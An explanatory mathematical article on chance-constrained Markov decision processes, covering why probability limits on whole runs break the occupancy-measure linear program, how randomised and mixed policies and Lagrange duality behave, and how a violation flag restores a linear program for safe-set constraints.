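# Chance-constrained Markov decision processes: why they are hard to solve and how they are approximated

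## Background: decision processes, expected-cost limits and the linear program

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of step-by-step choice in which the next state depends at random on the current state and action. Engineers and operations researchers use it to plan how to run machines, charge batteries or route vehicles, where every action earns a reward now and also changes what is possible later. Most such plans also have a drawback, such as wear, fuel use or exposure to danger. The easiest way to limit this drawback is to cap its average over many runs. A chance-constrained MDP instead caps the probability that a run goes wrong, for example by entering a dangerous state or exceeding a budget. The goal is to find the policy (the rule for choosing actions) that earns the most under this cap. With a cap on the average, the problem is a linear program of modest size that standard software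 solves routinely, but a cap on the probability can make it computationally hard.

### The model and its policies

A finite-horizon MDP runs for a fixed number of steps, $H$. It has finite sets of states and actions, and a probability distribution $\mu$ for the starting state. At step $h$ the process is in state $s_h$ and the decision-maker chooses an action $a_h$, which earns a reward $r_h(s_h,a_h)$ and incurs a cost $c_h(s_h,a_h)$. The process then moves to state $s'$ with probability $P_h(s' \mid s_h,a_h)$. Given the current state and action, the earlier history does not affect the probabilities of the next state, which is why the process is called "Markov". A trajectory is one complete run, $s_1,a_1,\dots,s_H,a_H$, and its total reward and total cost are the sums over all steps.

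The example is a machine that an operator runs for two shifts. The machine starts cool, and in each shift the operator runs it fast or slow, with wear as the cost. Running it fast in the first shift leaves it hot for the second with probability 1/2, while running it slow leaves it cool.

| State | Action | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| cool | fast | 8 | 1 |
| cool | slow | 2 | 0 |
| hot | fast | 8 | 3 |
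| hot | slow | 2 | 0 |

A deterministic policy fixes one action for each situation, and a randomised policy fixes a probability for each action. A Markov policy chooses based only on the current state and the time step. For example, "fast when cool, slow when hot" is a deterministic Markov policy. A history-dependent policy may use everything observed so far. "In the second shift, do the opposite of the first" is history-dependent because the current state doesn't determine the action. A machine that is cool at the start of the second shift may have run slow in the first, or may have run fast and stayed cool by luck, and the rule prescribes different actions in the two cases. A mixed policy picks one deterministic policy at random before the start and follows it throughout, as when an operator tosses a coin to choose between "fast, then slow" and "slow, then fast".

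Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022), in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, reserve "Markovian" for policies that depend on the current state but not on the time step. Most authors call these policies stationary. Such policies are too narrow a class for fixed-horizon problems, because the best action usually changes as the end approaches.

### Occupancy measures and the linear program

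An expected-cost constraint is a limit $C$ on the total cost averaged over trajectories, $\mathbb{E}^\pi\big[\sum_h c_h(s_h,a_h)\big] \le C$, where $\pi$ is the policy. An MDP with one or more such limits is a constrained MDP (CMDP). Without such limits, backward induction can solve an MDP by finding the best action in each state at the last step, then at the step before, and so on to the start. In *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020) warn that backward induction may fail once there is a constraint, and they credit Altman (1999) with the linear program that replaces it.

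The variables of the program are not the policy's action probabilities but its occupancy measure, the probability at each step that the process is in state $s$ and the decision-maker takes action $a$ there:

$$q_h^\pi(s,a) = \Pr\nolimits^\pi(s_h = s,\ a_h = a).$$

For the coin-tossing operator, $q_1(\text{cool},\text{fast})$ and $q_1(\text{cool},\text{slow})$ are both 1/2. In the second shift, the runs that began slow give $q_2(\text{cool},\text{fast}) = 1/2$, and the runs that began fast give $q_2(\text{cool},\text{slow}) = q_2(\text{hot},\text{slow}) = 1/4$.

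In these variables the CMDP is

$$
\begin{aligned}
\max_{q}\quad & \sum_{h,s,a} q_h(s,a)\, r_h(s,a)\\
\text{subject to}\quad & \sum_{h,s,a} q_h(s,a)\, c_h(s,a) \le C,\\
& \sum_a q_1(s,a) = \mu(s) \quad \text{for every } s,\\
& \sum_a q_h(s,a) = \sum_{s',a'} P_{h-1}(s \mid s',a')\, q_{h-1}(s',a') \quad \text{for every } s \text{ and } h \ge 2,\\
& q_h(s,a) \ge 0.
\end{aligned}
$$

The equalities are flow equations. They require the probability of being in a state at step $h$ to match the probability that flows into it from step $h-1$. A further expected-cost limit adds a single line. With $S$ states and $A$ actions there are $HSA$ variables and $HS$ flow equations, so the program grows in proportion to the description of the MDP. From a solution $q$ one reads off the policy

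$$\pi_h(a \mid s) = \frac{q_h(s,a)}{\sum_b q_h(s,b)},$$

and where the denominator is zero the process never reaches the state at that step, so any action will do.

The first reason the linear program works is that total reward and total cost are sums over steps. The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, even when the steps depend on one another, so the expected total cost is $\sum_{h,s,a} q_h(s,a)\,c_h(s,a)$, which is linear in $q$. The expected total reward is linear in $q$ for the same reason.

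The program also leaves out no useful policy. The formula for $\pi_h$ yields only Markov policies, but no history-dependent policy can do better, because for every policy there is a Markov policy with the same probability of each state-action pair at each step. Piunovskiy and Zhang (2023), in *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with a cemetery*, cite this result as the Derman–Strauch lemma. To prove it for finite MDPs, take any policy $\pi$, compute its occupancy measure, and define a Markov policy by the formula above. Both policies start from the same state distribution $\mu$. If they have the same state distribution at step $h$, they have the same distribution over state-action pairs there, because the Markov policy uses the average action frequencies of $\pi$ in each state. The distribution of the next state depends only on the current pair, so the state distributions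 also agree at step $h+1$ and, by induction, at every step up to the horizon.

For the coin-tossing operator, the construction gives a policy that runs the machine fast with probability 1/2 in the first shift. In the second shift, it runs a cool machine fast with probability $(1/2)/(3/4) = 2/3$ and always runs a hot one slow. Both policies have average earnings of 10 and average wear of 1, but the coin-tossing operator never runs fast twice, while the Markov policy does so in one run out of six. Laroche and colleagues stress that equal occupancy measures do not imply equal distributions over trajectories. This does not affect averages, but it means the linear program fails when the limit concerns whole runs.

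Now suppose the limit on average wear is $C = 2$. Always running fast earns 16 but has an average wear of 3. The best deterministic policy within the limit is "fast when cool, slow when hot", which earns 13 with an average wear of 1.5. The linear program's solution uses the remaining 0.5 by also running a hot machine fast with probability 1/3. The average wear is then $1 + \tfrac12\cdot 1 + \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac13\cdot 3 = 2$ and the average reward is 14.

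To show that 14 is the best possible, we can drop the wear limit and instead subtract a penalty of 2 from earnings for each unit of wear. We again use backward induction. In the second shift, a cool machine is worth 6 after the penalty if run fast and 2 if run slow, while a hot machine is worth 2 at either speed. In the first shift, running fast is worth $8 - 2 + \tfrac12(6+2) = 10$ and running slow is worth $2 + 6 = 8$. No policy therefore earns more than 10 after the penalty. A policy with an average wear of at most 2 has an average penalty of at most 4, so it earns at most 14 before the penalty. The penalty per unit of wear is a Lagrange multiplier, and methods that adjust such multipliers step by step are the main alternative to solving the linear program directly. Randomising between the two speeds on a hot machine loses nothing because both are worth the same at this penalty.

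The figure of 1/3 depends on how much of the allowance the other branches use, and neither the price nor the hot state alone explains it. That usage is not known when backward induction settles the last shift. *On constrained Markov decision processes*, a 1996 note, reports a more striking case in which the unique optimal policy breaks Bellman's principle of optimality, the rule that the remainder of an optimal plan is itself optimal from whatever state the process has reached.

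*Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that, for limits on long-run averages, a problem with $K$ constraints never requires randomising in more than $K$ states. The machine example has one constraint, and its policy randomises in one state. A similar bound holds for mixed policies, which choose a deterministic policy at random before the process starts. Piunovskiy and Zhang show that, for total costs in a process that eventually stops, $J$ constraints require mixing at most $J+1$ deterministic policies. The operator could toss a biased coin before the first shift, run fast throughout with probability 1/3, and otherwise run fast only when the machine is cool. The averages are again 14 and 2, although running fast throughout has an average wear of 3 and would break the limit on its own. Without randomising, the operator can achieve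 at most 13.

Much of the literature uses an infinite horizon and multiplies amounts at time $t$ by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1. The occupancy measure then adds up discounted visits over all times, the program has one flow equation per state instead of one per state and step, and a stationary policy suffices. *Convex Approximations of Random Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Varagapriya, Singh and Lisser, 2025) gives this version of the program.

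### From averages to probabilities

A limit on expected cost does not guarantee that any particular run stays within budget. A policy that costs 100 in 5% of runs and nothing otherwise has the same mean cost, 5, as one that costs 5 in every run, so no expected-cost limit can separate them. Yet only the first ever exceeds a budget of 10, and it does so in 5% of runs. Total wear in the machine example also varies between runs. Under the best policy for an average wear of 2, it is 1 in a third of runs, 2 in half of them and 4 in the remaining sixth.

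A chance constraint limits the probability of a violation directly. It allows at most a probability $\delta$ that a trajectory violates some requirement, and it counts each trajectory once, however often or badly the violation occurs. In its safe-set form the requirement is to stay out of a set $F$ of forbidden states:

$$\Pr\nolimits^\pi\big(s_h \in F \text{ for some } h\big) \le \delta.$$

In its cost-budget form the requirement is to keep the total cost within a budget $B$:

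$$\Pr\nolimits^\pi\Big(\sum_{h=1}^{H} c_h(s_h,a_h) > B\Big) \le \delta.$$

If the operator may start a shift with a hot machine in at most 10% of runs, the first shift can be fast with probability at most 0.2. If total wear may exceed 3 in at most 10% of runs, the policy that earned 14 is ruled out, because its wear exceeds 3 in 16.7% of runs.

The safe-set form is a special case of the cost-budget form in which each visit to $F$ has cost 1 and the budget is 0. It is worth treating separately because the decision-maker needs to remember only whether a violation has happened, whereas a general budget requires keeping track of the total cost so far.

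Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, use the discounted cost-budget form and allow several constraints, each with its own budget and $\delta$. They describe it as a stronger notion of safety than an expected-cost limit, with applications in energy systems, transport and financial markets. It is stronger in that it limits how often expensive runs occur, but neither kind of limit implies the other. A policy that costs 1,000 in 4% of runs and nothing otherwise satisfies a chance constraint with $B = 10$ and $\delta = 0.05$, but its mean cost is 40, which violates an expected-cost limit of 10. A chance constraint does not depend on the size of an overrun, so someone who also worries about the size needs a second limit.

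### Different problems under similar names

Some authors limit the risk at each step, requiring $\Pr^\pi(s_h \in F) \le \epsilon$ for every $h$. This problem is much easier because each probability is a sum of entries of the occupancy measure, so the limit adds only one linear inequality per step. It also gives a much weaker guarantee about whole runs. If the probability of a violation is exactly 1% at each of 100 steps, the probability of a violation somewhere in the run can be anywhere from 1% to 100%. It is 1% if the same 1% of runs are in the forbidden set at every step, about 63% if the steps are independent, and 100% if each run visits the forbidden set exactly once, at a step spread evenly over the 100.

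The other source of confusion is a literature on uncertain model parameters, which uses the very same name, "chance-constrained MDP". It goes back to Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*. Their starting point is that people estimate the rewards and transition probabilities of an MDP from data, so that a policy's actual performance often differs from what its designer expected. The aim is a policy whose average performance is good with high probability over the possible models. Nguyen, Lisser and Singh, in *Distributionally robust chance-constrained Markov decision processes*, state the problem for a random reward vector $\hat R$ as

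$$\max_{\pi,\,y}\ y \quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr\nolimits_{\hat R}\big(V(\pi,\hat R) \ge y\big) \ge 1-\epsilon,$$

where $V(\pi,\hat R)$ is the expected discounted reward. The averaging over trajectories has already happened inside $V$, and the only randomness left is in the model.

Suppose the machine's operator knows for certain that the chance of overheating is 1/2. The average wear of the 14-reward policy is then exactly 2, so a requirement that the average be at most 2 holds with probability 1. One run in six still ends with a wear of 4. More data would reduce uncertainty about the model without reducing the randomness of a single run.

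The mathematics differs as well. With known transition probabilities, $V$ is linear in the occupancy measure $\rho$, so the flow equations survive and only the coefficients of the objective are random. If the rewards follow a normal distribution, Nguyen and colleagues explain, the problem becomes a second-order cone program, a convex problem that solvers handle efficiently; random transition probabilities are harder and call for approximations. Later work drops the assumption that anyone knows the distribution of the parameters. Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, admit a whole set of distributions, and Nguyen and colleagues demand that the constraint hold for the worst distribution in such a set. If only the mean $m$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the rewards are known, and rewards may take any value, their problem is to maximise

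$$m^{\mathsf T}\rho - \sqrt{\tfrac{1-\epsilon}{\epsilon}}\;\big\lVert \Sigma^{1/2}\rho \big\rVert_2$$

over occupancy measures. At $\epsilon = 0.05$ the multiplier on the uncertainty term is about 4.36, against about 1.64 for normal rewards, which is the price of not knowing the shape of the distribution. Varagapriya and colleagues let costs and transition probabilities be random together. A reader who meets the name in a paper can check whether an expectation over trajectories sits inside the probability. If it does, the paper concerns uncertain parameters, and its convex programs do not solve the trajectory problem.

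### What "hard" means

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, where the length includes the digits of every number in the input. Linear programs can be solved in polynomial time, so an expected-cost CMDP can be too.

A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give a polynomial-time algorithm for every problem whose proposed solutions can be checked in polynomial time. Few researchers expect such an algorithm to exist. NP-hardness describes the worst case, and many instances of an NP-hard problem are easy.

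An algorithm runs in pseudo-polynomial time if its running time is polynomial in the numeric values of its inputs, rather than in the number of digits needed to write them. For example, a table with one row for each unit of a budget of 1,000,000 has a million rows, although the budget has only seven digits. Each additional digit makes the table ten times longer.

For each error $\epsilon > 0$, an approximation scheme gives a polynomial-time algorithm whose result is within a factor $1-\epsilon$ of the best value. The scheme is fully polynomial if the running time is also polynomial in $1/\epsilon$, so that halving the error multiplies the bound on the running time by at most a constant.

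## Stating the constraint, and why the original linear program fails

A probability is itself an average, so a chance constraint can look like one more expected-cost limit. Write $\tau$ for a trajectory, and let the indicator $\mathbf 1_{\text{viol}}(\tau)$ equal 1 if $\tau$ violates the requirement and 0 if it does not. The violation probability of a policy $\pi$ is the expectation of this indicator,

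$$v^\pi = \mathbb{E}^\pi\big[\mathbf 1_{\text{viol}}(\tau)\big],$$

and the chance constraint is $v^\pi \le \delta$. The linear program for expected costs could take this as an extra line if the indicator were a sum of terms, each depending on the state and action of a single step. It is not such a sum. For the safe-set form, Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2023), in *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies*, write the probability of staying safe as the expectation of a product, which gives

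$$\mathbf 1_{\text{viol}}(\tau) = 1 - \prod_{h=1}^{H} \mathbf 1[s_h \notin F].$$

In the cost-budget form the indicator is $\mathbf 1\big[\sum_h c_h(s_h,a_h) > B\big]$. It compares the total cost with $B$, so it generally cannot be split into a sum of per-step terms. Backward induction on the original states fails for the same reason. Schmid and colleagues point out that the penalty due at the last step depends on the whole trajectory, which cannot be recovered from the last state.

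### A two-step example

An example is a process with two steps and one state at each. The risky action has reward 1 and cost 1, and the safe action has reward 0 and cost 0. The budget is 1, so a total cost of 2 violates it.

| First action | Second action | Reward | Cost | Indicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safe | safe | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| safe | risky | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| risky | safe | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| risky | risky | 2 | 2 | 1 |

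No sum of per-step terms reproduces the last column. If the indicator were $f_1(a_1) + f_2(a_2)$, its values in the top and bottom rows would have the same sum as its values in the two middle rows, because both sums contain $f_1(\text{safe})$, $f_1(\text{risky})$, $f_2(\text{safe})$ and $f_2(\text{risky})$ once each. But the first sum is 1 and the second is 0.

With one state per step, a Markov policy consists of two numbers, the probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ of taking the risky action. The second choice cannot depend on the first, so the violation probability is $p_1p_2$. The expected reward is $p_1+p_2$.

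Let $\delta = 0.1$. The policy $(1,\,0.1)$ takes the risky action first and repeats it with probability 0.1, so it just meets the limit, as does $(0.1,\,1)$. Their midpoint $(0.55,\,0.55)$ has a violation probability of $0.55^2 = 0.3025$, about three times the limit, so the set of feasible Markov policies is not convex.

Because of this, a numerical search could stop at a policy far from the best one. The best feasible policies are $(1,\,0.1)$ and $(0.1,\,1)$, which each earn 1.1. Along the curve $p_1p_2 = 0.1$ that joins them, the reward falls to 0.63 at the point where both probabilities are 0.316. This lowest point still satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, the usual first-order conditions for a constrained optimum, because the reward and the violation probability increase fastest in the same direction there. An algorithm that stops when the conditions hold could therefore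 stop with 57% of the attainable reward. Lu and Yi's guarantee for their policy-gradient method bounds how far the result is from satisfying the KKT conditions, but not how far its reward is from the best.

### One occupancy measure, several violation probabilities

Now suppose the decision-maker tosses one fair coin before the start and follows $(1,\,0.1)$ on heads and $(0.1,\,1)$ on tails. The risky action then has probability 0.55 at each step, as under the midpoint policy, so the two occupancy measures are equal. But the violation probability is 0.1 whichever way the coin lands, and therefore 0.1 overall. The coin-toss policy is feasible, even though it has the same occupancy measure as the midpoint policy, which is far from feasible.

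The occupancy measure in which the risky action has probability 0.5 at each step allows an even wider spread:

| Policy | Violation probability |
|---|---|
| one coin at the start, to choose between "risky, then safe" and "safe, then risky" | 0 |
| a separate coin at each step | 0.25 |
| one coin at the start, to choose between "risky twice" and "safe twice" | 0.5 |

All three policies earn 1 on average. More generally, if the risky action has probabilities $q_1$ and $q_2$ at the two steps, the violation probability can be anything from $\max(0,\,q_1+q_2-1)$ to $\min(q_1,q_2)$. The occupancy measure records how often each action occurs at each step, but not which actions occur together in the same run.

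So no condition on the occupancy measure, linear or otherwise, can separate the feasible policies from the infeasible ones. At $\delta = 0.1$ only the first policy in the table is feasible, yet any test based on $q$ gives the same result for all three.

A weaker requirement is that an occupancy measure belong to at least one feasible policy. In the example, the measures that meet it are those with $q_1 + q_2 \le 1.1$, and a linear program with this extra inequality finds the correct optimal value, 1.1. However, the policy read off from the solution may be infeasible. Every point on the segment from $(1,\,0.1)$ to $(0.1,\,1)$ is optimal for the program, and the middle of the segment yields the Markov policy that has violations in 30% of runs. This outcome is likely with interior-point solvers, which tend to return the middle of a set of optimal solutions. With expected-cost limits, reading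 off a Markov policy is safe because the policy keeps the occupancy measure of the solution and therefore its average costs.

### What exactly is non-convex

Whether a set is convex depends on the variables used to describe it. Researchers often explain the difficulty of chance constraints by calling them non-convex. Lu and Yi write that a chance constraint is generally non-convex and leads to a generally non-convex feasible set. Schmid and colleagues list a non-convex feasible region among the obstacles to using joint chance constraints, which put one limit on all the steps together. These statements do not specify which variables describe the set.

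If the variables are a policy's action probabilities, expected-cost constraints are not convex either. Suppose the machine operator runs fast in the first shift with probability $p$. In the second shift, the operator runs fast with probability $u$ if the machine is hot and always runs slow if it is cool. The average wear is $p + 1.5\,pu$. With a limit of 1, the policies $(p,u) = (1,0)$ and $(0.4,\,1)$ are both feasible, but their midpoint $(0.7,\,0.5)$ has an average wear of 1.225. The linear program avoids this problem because the occupancy measure has an entry for the probability of running a hot machine fast in the second shift, which is $pu/2$. In the two-step example, however, the product $p_1p_2$ is the probability of a pair of actions at different steps, and the occupancy measure has no entry for such a pair.

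Convexity returns once such combinations have variables of their own. Let $x(\tau)$ be the probability of the complete trajectory $\tau$. Then

$$v^\pi = \sum_{\tau\ \text{violating}} x(\tau),$$

which is linear in $x$. Piunovskiy and Zhang state that the trajectory distributions of all policies, including history-dependent ones, form a convex set. The chance constraint cuts this set with one linear inequality, and what remains is convex. In the two-step example, writing $r$ for risky and $s$ for safe, the whole problem becomes

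$$\max\ x_{rs} + x_{sr} + 2x_{rr} \quad\text{subject to}\quad x_{rr} \le 0.1,\quad x_{ss}+x_{sr}+x_{rs}+x_{rr} = 1,\quad x \ge 0,$$

with the solution $x_{rr} = 0.1$, $x_{rs}+x_{sr} = 0.9$ and a reward of 1.1.

Mixing two policies by a coin toss never leads outside the class of history-dependent policies, even though the coin is not part of the history. The decision-maker can reproduce the effect of the coin by working out, from what has happened so far, how likely heads would have been. Consider again the fair coin that chooses between $(1,\,0.1)$ and $(0.1,\,1)$. An equivalent policy takes the risky action first with probability 0.55. A safe first action is possible only on tails, so after it the policy always takes the risky action. After a risky first action the odds are 10 to 1 in favour of heads, so the policy repeats the risky action with probability

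$$\tfrac{10}{11}\cdot 0.1 + \tfrac{1}{11}\cdot 1 = \tfrac{2}{11}.$$

The violation probability is $0.55 \cdot \tfrac{2}{11} = 0.1$, as before. Schmid and colleagues rely on this equivalence between mixed policies and randomised history-dependent ones throughout their proofs.

The occupancy measure is a linear function of the trajectory distribution, so a convex set of trajectory distributions gives a convex set of occupancy measures. *Absorbing Markov Decision Processes* (2025) uses this argument for the occupancy measures of all policies. The argument also applies to the feasible policies alone, so the occupancy measures that belong to at least one policy satisfying the chance constraint always form a convex set. In the example, this set is given by $q_1+q_2\le 1.1$.

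The price of the convex description is its size. For a longer process it is the old linear program with the complete history in place of the state. Its variables are the probabilities $x_h(\eta,s,a)$ of following the history $\eta = (s_1,a_1,\dots,s_{h-1},a_{h-1})$, reaching $s$ at step $h$ and taking action $a$ there, and its flow equations are

$$\sum_a x_h(\eta,s,a) = P_{h-1}(s \mid s_{h-1},a_{h-1})\; x_{h-1}(\eta).$$

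With 10 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, the program for expected costs has 800 variables, while the program over full histories can have more than $40^{20}$, or about $10^{32}$. A shorter record of the past often works as well as the full history. A safe-set constraint requires remembering only one bit, but for a cost budget the record can still be long enough to make the problem NP-hard.

Non-convexity appears when a class of policies does not contain all mixtures of its members, as with Markov policies on the original state. The coin toss between $(1,\,0.1)$ and $(0.1,\,1)$ makes the second action depend on the first, and no Markov policy can produce that dependence. *Convex Analysis in Decentralized Stochastic Control, Strategic Measures and Optimal Solutions* (2016) studies convexity more generally, for teams whose members act one after another. The set of trajectory distributions is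 convex if every member knows what the earlier members observed and did, but not otherwise. A Markov policy in the two-step example is like a team of two in which the second member cannot see what the first did and tosses a separate coin.

Deterministic policies are another such class, since the average of two different deterministic policies is randomised. The cause here is the restriction to deterministic policies rather than the chance constraint. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024) notes that this restriction also makes the occupancy-measure description nonconvex under expected-cost constraints.

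Calling a chance constraint "non-convex" is thus accurate for Markov or deterministic policies and wrong for history-dependent ones. Schmid and colleagues also write that the non-convexity affects per-step limits and joint limits equally. For a finite MDP, this may hold for action probabilities, but it fails for occupancy measures, where a per-step limit is a linear inequality. Using "non-convex" without these distinctions also misplaces the difficulty. A convex formulation always exists, but computation is hard because that formulation may be enormous.

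### Lagrange multipliers and the convex hull

A Lagrange multiplier replaces the constraint by a penalty. Let $R^\pi$ be the expected total reward of $\pi$, and for a multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$ let

$$D(\lambda) = \max_\pi\ \big[R^\pi - \lambda\,(v^\pi - \delta)\big].$$

A feasible policy has $v^\pi \le \delta$, so the penalty term cannot reduce its score below $R^\pi$. Hence $D(\lambda)$ is never below the best feasible reward. The dual value is the smallest $D(\lambda)$ over all $\lambda$, and the duality gap is the dual value minus the best feasible reward. Schmid and colleagues minimise a cost, so their dual value cannot exceed the optimum, but their appendix states this inequality backwards.

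Their proof that mixed policies have no gap is geometric. We can plot each deterministic policy, including the history-dependent ones, as a point with its violation probability on the horizontal axis and its reward on the vertical axis. (They plot cost and the probability of safety, which gives the same picture with both axes reversed.) A mixed policy that picks $\pi_1$ with probability $\eta$ and $\pi_2$ otherwise has reward $\eta R^{\pi_1} + (1-\eta)R^{\pi_2}$, and its violation probability is the same weighted average of $v^{\pi_1}$ and $v^{\pi_2}$, so its point lies on the segment between the other two. Mixed policies therefore fill the convex hull of the deterministic points, the smallest convex set that contains them.

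Let $\phi(\delta)$ be the best reward of a mixed policy with a violation probability of at most $\delta$. Because the hull is convex, $\phi$ is a concave function, and some straight line with a slope $\lambda^* \ge 0$ touches its graph at $\delta$ and has the entire hull on or below it:

$$R^\pi \le \phi(\delta) + \lambda^*\,(v^\pi - \delta)\quad\text{for every } \pi.$$

Moving the last term to the left gives $D(\lambda^*) \le \phi(\delta)$. Since $D(\lambda^*)$ is also at least the best feasible reward, the two are equal and the gap is zero.

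In the two-step example, the deterministic policies give the points $(0,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,2)$. Their convex hull is a triangle whose upper edge is the line $R = 1 + v$, so the multiplier is 1 and $\phi(0.1) = 1.1$. An optimal policy takes the risky action twice in 10% of runs and once in the rest.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves the corresponding result for expected-cost constraints, also using the concavity of the best reward as a function of the limits. It assumes Slater's condition, which requires a policy that strictly satisfies the constraints. A finite MDP doesn't need this condition because its hull is a polygon, which has a touching line of finite slope wherever the problem is feasible. With continuous states or actions, the slope may become infinite at the edge of feasibility, and Schmid and colleagues assume that a finite optimal multiplier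 exists.

Their claim that two deterministic policies suffice to reach every point of the hull is too strong for a finite MDP. The centre of the triangle, with a violation probability of 1/3 and a reward of 1, requires the policies at all three corners. Two policies are enough for the optimum, however, because it lies on an edge of the hull.

The need to mix has a practical side. With $\lambda$ slightly above 1, the best policy in the example takes the risky action once and never violates. With $\lambda$ slightly below 1, it takes the risky action twice and always violates. Tuning the multiplier and then using the single deterministic policy that comes out can never give a violation probability of 0.1, however fine the tuning. Schmid and colleagues search for the multiplier by bisection, which works because raising $\lambda$ never raises the violation probability of the best policy. At each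 stage they hold a multiplier $\lambda_-$ whose policy violates too often and a multiplier $\lambda_+$ whose policy is safe enough. They then choose the safer policy with the probability

$$p = \frac{v_- - \delta}{v_- - v_+},$$

where $v_-$ and $v_+$ are the two violation probabilities, so that the mixture violates with probability exactly $\delta$. Both multipliers give an upper bound on the best reward, namely $R_- - \lambda_-(v_- - \delta)$ and $R_+ + \lambda_+(\delta - v_+)$. Averaging these bounds with weights $1-p$ and $p$ shows that the mixture loses at most

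$$p(1-p)\,(\lambda_+ - \lambda_-)\,(v_- - v_+) \;\le\; \tfrac14(\lambda_+ - \lambda_-).$$

Each further bisection step halves the right-hand side. *Joint Chance Constrained Optimal Control via Linear Programming* (2024) instead computes the optimal multiplier, then builds the mixture from two deterministic policies that are optimal at that multiplier.

### Where a gap remains

Without randomisation, the best feasible reward in the two-step example is 1. The dual value is still 1.1, because for any fixed $\lambda$ a deterministic policy attains the maximum in $D(\lambda)$. The gap of 0.1 is exactly the reward lost by not randomising. Such gaps also occur under expected-cost limits, as when the machine operator earned 13 without randomising and 14 with it. In continuous state spaces they can disappear, because the random variation of the state can replace randomisation by the policy. *Deterministic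 Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods* proves that deterministic policies have no gap under expected-cost constraints if the process is non-atomic, meaning roughly that no single state ever has positive probability.

Randomised Markov policies close the gap in the two-step example, since $(1,\,0.1)$ earns the full 1.1, but they don't always do so. If the budget is 0 instead of 1, a single risky action is a violation, and a Markov policy violates with probability $1-(1-p_1)(1-p_2)$. At $\delta = 0.1$, the best Markov policy sets both probabilities to $1-\sqrt{0.9} \approx 0.051$ and earns 0.103. A mixed policy that takes the risky action twice in 10% of runs and never in the others earns 0.2, because a second risky action in the same run adds reward without raising the violation probability. No policy can earn more, since a run with a violation earns at most 2 and any other run earns 0.

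| | Budget 1: violation if both actions are risky | Budget 0: violation if any action is risky |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible set in $(p_1,p_2)$ | not convex | convex |
| Best deterministic policy | 1 | 0 |
| Best randomised Markov policy | 1.1 | 0.103 |
| Best mixed policy, equal to the dual value | 1.1 | 0.2 |

Whether the feasible set of Markov policies is convex does not determine whether multipliers will work. With a budget of 1, the set is not convex, but randomised Markov policies have no duality gap. With a budget of 0, the dual value is almost twice the best reward of a Markov policy, even though the set is convex. The convex hull argument depends on the attainable pairs of violation probability and reward, in particular on whether their upper boundary is concave.

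Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Flipping-based Policy for Chance-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, prove that an optimal policy can toss a biased coin between two actions in each state. Their constraint is different from a limit on the whole trajectory, because it requires that whenever the process is in a safe state, it remain safe for the next $T$ steps with probability at least $1-\alpha$. This limit starts afresh at every step, so the policy can balance reward and safety separately in each state. When the limit applies once to the whole trajectory, tossing a separate coin in each state can earn less than tossing one coin before the start. In the table, with a budget of 0, separate coins earn 0.103 and a single coin earns 0.2.

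That single coin flip decides in advance which runs will violate the constraint, and some users will find this unacceptable. Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, give a one-step example in which one action costs 0 and is always unsafe, while the other costs 1 and is safe half the time. If the required probability of safety is 25%, the only optimal policy is to choose each action with probability 1/2. The controller therefore takes the always-unsafe action in half of all runs, because it costs less. They consider this reasonable when a violation is reversible, as when a building is a few degrees too warm, but meaningless when the violation is a crash, because the fuel an aeroplane saved before crashing is irrelevant. Their alternative is to minimise the cost of the safe trajectories only. The objective then also depends on the whole trajectory,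 so they add the cost accumulated so far to the state.

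## Safe-set constraints: one remembered bit restores the linear program

A safe-set constraint requires only one bit of memory, which records whether the run has already entered the forbidden set $F$. Schmid and colleagues add this bit to the state. The chance constraint then becomes an ordinary expected-cost constraint on a somewhat larger MDP, which a linear program solves exactly.

### The violation flag

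The flag $b_h$ is 1 as long as the run has stayed out of $F$, and it is 0 from the first forbidden state onwards:

$$b_1 = \mathbf 1[s_1 \notin F], \qquad b_{h+1} = b_h\,\mathbf 1[s_{h+1}\notin F].$$

A flag of 0 can never return to 1, because each new value is a multiple of the old one. At the last step the flag equals $\prod_{h} \mathbf 1[s_h\notin F]$, the product that no sum of per-step terms could reproduce on the original states. On the augmented states $(s,b)$ it is simply part of the final state. Let $x_h(s,b,a)$ be the probability that at step $h$ the process is in state $s$ with flag $b$ and the decision-maker takes action $a$. Then

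$$\Pr\nolimits^\pi(\text{safe}) = \mathbb{E}^\pi[b_H] = \sum_{s,a} x_H(s,1,a),$$

which is linear in $x$. The augmented process is still Markov. The next state depends on the current state and action as before, and the old flag and the new state together determine the new flag.

### The linear program and its size

The program is the one for expected costs, with a flag attached to every state:

$$
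\begin{aligned}
\max_{x}\quad & \sum_{h,s,b,a} x_h(s,b,a)\, r_h(s,a)\\
\text{subject to}\quad & \sum_{s,a} x_H(s,0,a) \le \delta,\\
& \sum_a x_1(s,b,a) = \mu(s)\,\mathbf 1\big[b = \mathbf 1[s\notin F]\big],\\
& \sum_a x_h(s,b,a) = \sum_{s',b',a'} P_{h-1}(s\mid s',a')\,\mathbf 1\big[b = b'\,\mathbf 1[s\notin F]\big]\,x_{h-1}(s',b',a') \quad (h\ge 2),\\
& x \ge 0.
\end{aligned}
$$

The indicators in the flow equations send probability to the copy of the state with the correct flag. A solution gives the policy as before, with the pair $(s,b)$ in place of the state.

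This policy is optimal among all policies, including those that use the full history, by the Derman–Strauch lemma applied to the augmented MDP. It is also always feasible, because the violation probability is now a sum of entries of $x$, whereas a policy read off on the original states may not be.

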